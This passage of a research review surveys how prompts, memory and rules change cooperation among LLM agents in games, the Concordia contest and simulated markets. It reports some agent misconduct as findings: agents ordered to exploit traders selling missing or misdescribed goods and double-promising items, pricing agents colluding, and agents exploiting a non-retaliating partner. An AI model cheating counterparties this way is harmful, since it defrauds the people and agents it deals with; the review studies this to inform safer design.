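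The table has almost the same phrases as the bullet list, but it labels the long-term payoff as the "Goal" and competitiveness as a "Style". GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with the table, so the phrases alone can't explain why its cooperation fell with the bullet list, but the list's missing order of priority might. Gemini's cooperation fell equally with both rewritten versions, which suggests that the cause was either the new phrases or the loss of ordinary sentences. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because no condition kept the paragraph's exact words and changed only the layout.

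The code counted replies it could not parse as defections, so a model that had trouble with the answer format would seem less cooperative than it was. This probably didn't cause GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation, since the required answer format was the same for every persona.

A smaller rewording had no such effect. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now", neither of which mentions the agent's goals. The rewording changed a measure of how efficient the outcomes were for the players by only 0.007 (95% interval 0 to 0.014).

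Ye and colleagues measured how wording changes the cooperation rate, not how it changes the effect of a scaffold component. If a new wording lowers cooperation equally with and without a reflection step, the effect of reflection stays the same. But the starting rate limits how much a component can raise cooperation. For GPT-5.2, the limit is 1.8 points with the paragraph persona and 77 points with the bullet-list persona, so two teams that tested the same component, each with a different persona, could reach opposite conclusions about whether it was useful.

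### Describing the game and its history

The researchers also varied the description of the game while keeping the plain persona. A "moralized" version described the choices as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, while a "risk" version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable. The moralized version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with standard game-theory language. The largest gap between any two descriptions was 3.3 points for Claude, 8.8 for DeepSeek and 9.0 for Gemini, although Gemini's was not statistically significant.

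GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description, since its rate rose by 19.3 points from there and can't exceed 100%. In the persona experiment, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same plain persona. The paper does not discuss this gap of at least 17 points, which may arise because the main prompt template and the standard description give the same payoffs in different words.

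In a third test, the experimenters showed the past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. The largest difference between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. It was 13.8 for Gemini, but Gemini's runs varied too much to rule out chance. In all four models, the format of the history mattered less than the format of the persona. But these agents never had more than nine past rounds to read, so the test is weak evidence on whether a summary would prevent the decline that Liu and colleagues found with 80 rounds.

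### Amplification

A change in wording can have a larger or smaller effect once agents respond to each other. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripts: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. Let Δ be the change in the cooperation rate when one format replaces another. The average size of the change against the scripts is

S_fixed = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|)/4

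and the amplification is

A = |Δ between two copies| − S_fixed

A is positive when the wording matters more between two copies of the model than against the scripts. For GPT-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the bullet list changed cooperation by 0.27 against the scripts and 0.75 between copies, so A was 0.48. The change was also larger between copies for Claude (0.78 versus 0.32) and Gemini (0.36 versus 0.07), but smaller for DeepSeek (0.01 versus 0.10).

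A simple model shows how mutual reaction can enlarge an effect. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability q after its partner defects and q + r after its partner cooperates. Against a script that ignores the agent's moves, a new wording that lowers q by 0.10 lowers cooperation by 10 points. Between two copies, each agent also responds to the other's lower cooperation. In a long game, their cooperation rate x settles where

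x = q + rx, so x = q/(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, lowering q from 0.18 to 0.08 reduces cooperation from 90% to 40%. The 10-point change has become a 50-point change.

GPT-5.2's results seem to show this kind of feedback. Its payoffs with the bullet list imply that the two agents both cooperated or both defected in more than 90% of rounds.

Agents' reactions to each other can also shrink an effect. If r is negative, agents cooperate less after a partner cooperates, so each agent's response partly offsets the other's change. An effect also shrinks when cooperation is already near its maximum. DeepSeek's payoff fell by exactly as much as it would have if its pairs had cooperated in every round with the paragraph prompt, and only one agent had defected in a few rounds with the bullet-list prompt. With so much cooperation, a difference that appeared against scripted partners had little chance to appear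 between copies of the model.

The threat of retaliation can also hide a difference between prompts. Replacing GPT-5.2's paragraph with the table changed its cooperation by 0.59 against the scripts but only 0.01 when copies played each other. Ye and colleagues reported in May that when the script always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so in every round the agents with the paragraph must have cooperated and those with the table must have defected. Against a copy that could retaliate, both versions almost always cooperated. A developer who tested only copies would therefore miss that agents with the table exploit a partner that never retaliates.

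But the agents' reactions to their partners' moves can't explain the whole difference between the two settings. The agents with the table defected against the cooperative script from the first round, when there were no moves to react to. If they had also defected in the first round against copies, they could have cooperated in at most 90% of rounds, but they cooperated in 97%.

The prompts may explain this. Agents facing a script were told that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy, while agents facing a copy were told that it was another model "with the same prompt framing". An agent told that its partner shares its instructions has a reason to expect similar choices, and Kundu and colleagues found that this expectation alone can make several models cooperate. The amplification measure therefore combines the effect of agents reacting to each other with the effect of what the prompt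 tells them about their partner.

### Fixed and changing partners

When partners change every round, the victim of a defection can rarely retaliate, so people should cooperate less than they do with a fixed partner.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open-weight models with people from an earlier 100-round experiment. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93% to 88%, Phi's rose from 28% to 50%, and Llama 3.1's also rose.

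Gao and Raffo suggest that several models have a strong default towards cooperation, which is plausible but hard to establish with this design. Each model appears to have played each version only once. The version with changing partners also removed the history from the agent's prompt and paired the agent with one that had no memory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing partners.

Qwen's constant cooperation may reflect a bias towards one answer option rather than a preference for cooperation. The agents answered with a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow. Blue always meant cooperation and always came first in the prompt.

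*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a broader comparison, also found that models behaved little like people. It reports that people cooperate in 20 to 50% of choices across prisoner's dilemma studies, and none of the twelve models it tested had a cooperation rate in that range. People tend to contribute less as a public goods game goes on, but seven of the eleven models with complete data contributed more at the end than at the start. Eight of the eleven started close to the human level but none finished close to it, so a test with only one round would have missed most of the difference.

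### Changing the stakes

An agent can also keep cooperating when the reason to cooperate is gone. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys those units with probability p.

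If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off than contributing nothing only when p is above one half. When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so every contribution is wasted.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk. When asked in separate calls which strategy would earn more, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed about the same.

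The base prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference. The goal again made a clear difference, as telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced zero-risk contributions in most models.

The agents also adapted poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed one model in a group with five scripted players. These players either never contributed, which put the target out of reach, or always contributed 4, which was enough to reach it without the model's help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so.

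Success among copies was also a poor guide to success in mixed groups. If everyone gives exactly 2 units a round, the pool reaches exactly 120. If one agent skips its last payment, the pool ends at 118. At a risk of 90%, that agent's expected payoff then falls from 20 to 2.2, and each of the others' falls to 2. Mixed groups often failed this way because one agent gave too little in the last round, though groups that had overpaid could absorb the shortfall. The problem had not appeared in groups of copies. Liu and colleagues likewise had to mix agents with different history lengths to see when those with long memories dragged down their partners.

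Changing the payoffs doesn't always change behaviour. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their one-shot prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10, the models' choices stayed much the same. Han and colleagues found that payoff scale strongly affected choices, but they also tested payoffs below 1, where choices changed most abruptly.

Kundu and colleagues also increased the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner, without changing what the cooperator gives up. This should make agents cooperate with less similar partners, according to the calculation that many of their models used. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did so, and were close to full cooperation once similarity reached 10 to 30%. GPT's choices did not change.

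### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest tested whole scaffolds in new situations with unfamiliar partners. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents, all built around Gemma 2. The teams had two months to test their agents in published scenarios. The organisers then scored the final versions in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen.

The scenarios came from five settings. Contestants on a reality show played social dilemmas, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The final scenarios were new versions of these problems, with changes to details such as the time, the place and the number of players.

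Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most players used the submitted scaffold and a minority followed a strategy written by the organisers. This tested whether a group of similar agents could keep cooperating and resist an uncooperative newcomer. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others' way of cooperating, so an agent that did well only among copies of itself would do badly.

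Smith and colleagues report an average score of 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible score in a scenario and 1 is the best. Only five submissions did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Most of the others did no better, and some did worse.

The best agents then played each other in a final round. The table gives their Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, as in chess. Ratings can be compared only within a column, because the opponents differed between columns.

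| Agent | How it chose its actions | Unseen scenarios | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | Looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | Built a model of the situation and the other players, then reasoned as a trusted adviser | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | Scored the possible loss from each action and chose the lowest | 1562 | 1533 |
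| super_agent | Considered the other agents' mental states and followed a cautious strategy | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Picked one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

MegaMind led the baseline by 111 Elo points in the unseen scenarios, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. It fell from first place to last in the final round, where the opponents were stronger and had different designs. A method for countering the earlier opponents may not have worked on them.

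The ranking also depends on how the organisers combined the results. Three other methods put MegaMind fourth in the final and the baseline last, though all four methods gave the same top three agents. In the earlier phase, however, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth depending on the method. The evidence that MegaMind fell from first place is therefore stronger than the evidence that it came last.

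Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were the hardest. Needing any one of these skills lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the logs, agents also got distracted from their task or lost track of their goals, and participants complained that what an agent said often didn't match what it then did.

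Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the published scenarios than in the unseen ones. Smith and colleagues say the teams may have overfitted, adapting their scaffolds too closely to the scenarios they could practise on. But participants said the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could have caused some of the drop.

The contest can't show which part of a scaffold helped, because each team combined memory, reasoning, planning and role instructions in its own way. It also can't show whether the same designs would win with a stronger model. Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures to limitations of Gemma 2, and a scaffold that compensated for those limitations may be unnecessary with a better model.

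### Auditing a claim about cooperation

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) to deal with this kind of sensitivity. It separates changes in how researchers present a simulation, such as the format of a persona or the order of instructions, from changes to the simulation itself, such as the model, the memory length or the number of agents.

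A companion "audit card" sets out five steps. Suppose a team wants to claim that a reflection step makes GPT-5.2 agents more cooperative.

1. The team states the claim and what has to remain true, for instance that reflection raises cooperation by at least 10 points.
2. It lists what it could vary and decides which variations matter to the claim. The number of rounds could be a real condition for reflection to work, whereas the layout of the persona should be irrelevant.
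3. Before running anything, it records the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the standard for success.
4. It reports the size and uncertainty of the effect under each alternative.
5. It gives one of four verdicts. The claim is "robust" if it holds throughout and "scope-limited" if it holds only under some relevant conditions, such as open-ended games. It is "implementation-sensitive" if an irrelevant choice, such as a bullet list, overturns it. If there are too few runs to tell, it is "inconclusive".

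Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in their prisoner's dilemma. They judged the claim implementation-sensitive because changing the persona's format changed cooperation by 75 points.

That verdict depends on the second step. If the bullet list gives the agent different priorities, the persona's format is a relevant condition and the claim is scope-limited instead. An audit therefore needs to check that two prompts mean the same thing, for example by asking people who don't know the results what each prompt tells the agent to do.

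Another objection is that an audit can require too many games. Testing one component with three persona formats, three game descriptions, four kinds of partner and four models takes 288 conditions, because each combination must be run with and without the component. At 30 runs per condition, that is 8,640 games. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues answer that the extent of the audit should depend on the claim. An exploratory result needs only a few checks, while a simulation meant to guide policy needs the most. They also advise researchers to start with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, and to test several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

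Audits can also produce conflicting results. Both papers also simulated 100 GPT-5.2 agents on a social network and measured how much they interacted with others who shared their views. In May, showing each agent ten posts instead of five significantly increased this tendency, while making agents active more often did not. In October, the results were the other way round. Each paper used 30 runs per condition, so even an audit of that size may need repeating before researchers can tell which choices matter.

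## Can designers of deployed systems rely on these choices?

Designers can assume that scaffold effects generalize, test for them in their own systems, or leave the agents as they are and change the rules under which they interact. Some evidence supports each approach.

### General rules or local tests

Some effects, such as those of a long history and the universalization prompt, rarely change direction, which supports general rules. Memory and role prompts also have large effects outside economic games. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which researchers gave one agent another agent's memory or persona. Across twenty pairs of agents, either change moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. But whether such a transfer would raise cooperation depends on the donor.

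Many effects change direction between settings, which is a reason for designers to test them in their own systems. In Han and colleagues' games with larger payoffs, replacing a selfish role prompt with a cooperative one lowered cooperation by about 11 points on average, but that average has the wrong sign for three of the five models. Similarly, in the Concordia contest, whole scaffolds often scored much lower in scenarios the contestants had not practised on.

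A designer can still use an experiment that predicts this badly to decide what to test, and for that purpose the spread of the effects matters more than their average. The five role-prompt effects differ by up to 90 points, so picking a role prompt without testing it risks a large error. Switching on thinking changed cooperation by at most two points in both models that Affonso compared, so testing that choice is less likely to change a decision.

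### Changing the rules of interaction

Even a well-tested prompt works only while whoever runs the agent keeps using it. The operator of a marketplace doesn't write the role prompts for its customers' agents, and a customer who would gain by defecting has a reason to delete a prompt that tells the agent to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent.

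The CoopEval benchmark uses a prisoner's dilemma and the same public goods game, trust game and traveler's dilemma that Liu and colleagues used. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompt told them to maximise their own points. In single rounds with no added rules, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about 20% of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other three games.

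Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rule. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see how a new partner had recently behaved. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can help players tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment.

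Mediation and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting.

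A contract moves points between players. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to more successful agents.

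| Rule | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the equal mix. The scores in the last column are near-perfect because models that handle the rules badly, such as GPT-4o, become rare, not because any model learned to cooperate.

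Designers who change the rules still have to test them. In theory, all of these rules can sustain full cooperation, yet the results ranged from 23% to 80%. They also varied between models. Under mediation, Gemini with reasoning achieved 87% of the possible gain and GPT-4o only 24%. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning achieved 114% and Claude 56%. Contracts transfer points from one player to another, so one player can get more than 100%, and an agent's owner can do poorly even when the group total is high.

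The scaffold may matter under the new rules too. Tewolde and colleagues varied how many past rounds agents could see in the prisoner's dilemma, between two and four. Shorter records were associated with better results under reputation but made little difference under repetition. The researchers left testing purpose-built scaffolds to future work, so it is unknown whether a memory system or a role prompt would change the ranking of the rules.

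Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and an agreement that benefits its members can harm everyone else. For example, a contract that fined sellers for cutting prices would support the kind of collusion that pricing agents have already shown without a contract.

### Letting agents write the rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in GovSim's fishery make binding laws. An agent could propose a law as a short Python program, for instance to cap catches or share out savings. Software checked the program and previewed its effects, then the agents voted, and any law that won a majority stayed in force. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

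Lawmaking raised the survival rate from 52.5% to 75% (from 21 to 30 of 40 runs) when the full lake could sustain a catch of 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35. A run counted as survival if the lake lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. The p-value was 0.035 for this comparison alone but 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons, so the result needs replication.

Lawmaking did not help when the lake's capacity shrank until it could feed only four agents. The survival rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them, a difference of one run. Agents often proposed removing members, which would have reduced the demand for fish, but they rarely voted for it.

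Under this fatal scarcity, extended reasoning raised the survival rate to 27.5%, as did a shared treasury of 100 units. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, which the survival measure doesn't count as failure, but ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five agents.

Wording also affected the votes. Rehm showed voters different versions of one removal law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when removal would come later and the preview showed no victim. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. Designers who let agents make rules therefore have to test how the scaffold's presentation of each proposal affects the vote.

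### When helping costs nothing

Changing the incentives should matter less when agents lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested this with groups of ten copies of the same model. For 20 rounds, the agents worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, which other agents often held. Agents lost nothing by sending a copy of a piece, and every agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and immediately submitting finished tasks.

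A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to share or that they were unable to organise the work. To find out which, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents still chose whether to answer them, so a low score suggested that they were unwilling to share. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested that they were unable to organise the work.

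The researchers then gave both jobs back to the agents and tried three remedies. The first was a protocol instructing agents to request what they needed, share when asked and submit at once. The second was a bonus for each piece shared, worth 10% of a task. The third hid public messages and other agents' revenue. The table gives average output over five runs as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

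| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
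| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |

OpenAI's o3 was the model most clearly unwilling to share information. It did well when software shared the information but badly when it had to decide whether to share, and the bonus nearly tripled its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at requesting information and finishing tasks.

The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, even though this should have made its work easier. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, and its private reasoning almost never mentioned withholding information. The automated requests may have been more than it could handle.

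The protocol raised average output for all eight models and did better than the bonus for seven, sometimes by very little. Only o3 did clearly better with the bonus. The paper recommends the protocol for models that lack ability and the bonus for models that lack willingness, but GPT-5-mini, one of the supposedly unwilling models, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus.

Hiding information doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but from a very low level. This remedy also removed the agents' record of their own past thoughts, so either change could have caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell, but its runs varied so much that the decline may have been due to chance.

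In a team with a shared goal, a clear instruction may therefore improve cooperation more than a new incentive would. An instruction is less likely to be enough when the agents' owners want different things.

### How deployed systems differ from the games

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Their results show several ways deployed agents differ from players in a game, although the exact shares may have changed since the work ended in November 2025.

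In a typical game, an agent picks from a few actions, and the code carries out each one correctly. Deployed agents use tools, for example to search databases, send messages or change records. They can harm others by misusing a tool, even if they chose to cooperate.

Deployed agents can also take many steps between interactions, so a partner's past behaviour may take up only a small part of a memory full of search results and error messages. Nobody in the games could stop a bad decision, whereas 68% of agents in the survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

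Most of the games pair copies of one model, but 59% of the deployed agents combined several models. Teams often did this to save money or to handle speech. A single team usually controls all the models in these systems. Agents from rival companies are a harder case, because neither company knows the other's model or scaffold.

About 93% of the deployed agents served people, who can gain or lose real money and may have conflicting interests, whereas the points that agents earn in games don't belong to any person.

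The base model can also differ from the version tested in an experiment, because a provider may update it without changing the product name or telling the designer. Even planned upgrades cause problems. Pan and colleagues report that prompts and tests become tied to one model's behaviour, and that one team kept older models running because newer ones could break its workflows.

### Marketplaces and live platforms

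No known study of a marketplace or live platform isolates the effect of memory, reasoning, reflection, plan notes or a role prompt on cooperation. The closest studies vary a different factor, measure an outcome other than cooperation, or let people choose their own instructions.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. In two of the four parallel markets, each agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, assigned at random. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12.

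Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether an item sold or what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but mostly because they had asked for more to begin with. Since participants chose their own bargaining style, those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect.

Another experiment suggests that owners' instructions can matter. Imas and colleagues had people write prompts for negotiating agents that all used the same model, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that the results varied more than in negotiations between people.

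*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test, but in a simulated market. One hundred agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, choosing from 31 types of action. The researchers then made copies of the market and ran each for another week. In each copy, 20 agents used one of five test models and received ordinary instructions, deadlines with trading targets, or orders to exploit other traders. The copies were otherwise identical at the start.

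When given deadlines and targets, all five models tried more often to promise one item to several buyers, and total attempts rose from 71 to 107. Agreed deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921, which would account for more than half of the extra attempts if the rate per deal had stayed the same. The instructions combined sales and purchase targets with payment deadlines and price limits, and each combination ran only once, so the study can't show which part caused the change.

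Instructions to exploit others affected models very differently. The share of a seller's deals that went through with missing or misdescribed goods rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 15.2% to 16.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. A designer who tested only the smaller model would have badly underestimated the risk with the larger one.

The same market also gives some support to changing the rules. Agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when ordered to exploit others. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if buyers who inspected an item would always notice such problems and refuse to pay. The averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18, so almost all the profit from cheating disappeared. But the agents never traded under this rule, and they might have found ways around it.

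*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) is the study closest to live conditions. Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent had default settings, and each of the others differed from it in personality file, model, or operating rules and memory. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across personalities and from 92 to 216 across models. The personality file evidently matters on a live platform, but the study measured writing style and topic choice, not cooperation. It also had only one agent per configuration.

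### Testing one component

Suppose a company runs ten agents that share a daily quota of database searches. It wants to know whether the quota would last longer if each agent saw the last five days of use instead of the last 50. It could test this in five steps:

1. Fix the model version. The company records the exact version, settings and prompts, and avoids any product name that the provider could redirect to a new model.
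2. Vary one component. Only the history length differs between the two versions of the system, and both start from copies of the same saved state. The company then repeats a smaller test with reworded prompts, as the TRAILS audit recommends.
3. Use realistic partners and stakes. The test includes the models and tasks the company expects, as well as an agent that takes more than its share. It also uses the full group size. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* doubled its groups to 20 agents, the possible output nearly doubled, but DeepSeek-R1's output did not rise.
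4. Check the welfare of outsiders. Agents could preserve the quota by refusing legitimate searches, so the company also counts unanswered customers. For pricing agents, it would check what customers pay.
5. Retest after updates. A new model, prompt or tool can change the effect, so the company keeps the old version available until the new one has passed the same test.

### How many games?

The number of games depends on the smallest difference that would change the company's decision. Suppose each game yields one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the quota lasted all day. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, each version of the system needs about

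n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real difference. To tell 50% from 60%, the company needs

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

independent games per version. With only 30, the detectable gap is about 36 points if both rates have the maximum variance of 0.25, and slightly less otherwise. A test of that size could easily find an effect like the 75-point fall that a bullet list caused in GPT-5.2, but it would usually miss one of 10 points.

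Making each game longer adds less information than running more games. If an agent makes ten decisions in a game and any two have a correlation of 0.5, the ten provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent decisions. The company would then need about 212 games per version, compared with 39 if the decisions were independent.

Retesting after a model update takes another 385 games per version. Showing that the update changed the component's effect by 10 points takes about 785 games in each of four conditions.

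A test of averages can also miss rare harm. If none of 385 games includes a serious failure, such as one agent using up the whole quota, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/385, or about 0.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that handles 1,000 such interactions a day could then have up to about eight serious failures daily.
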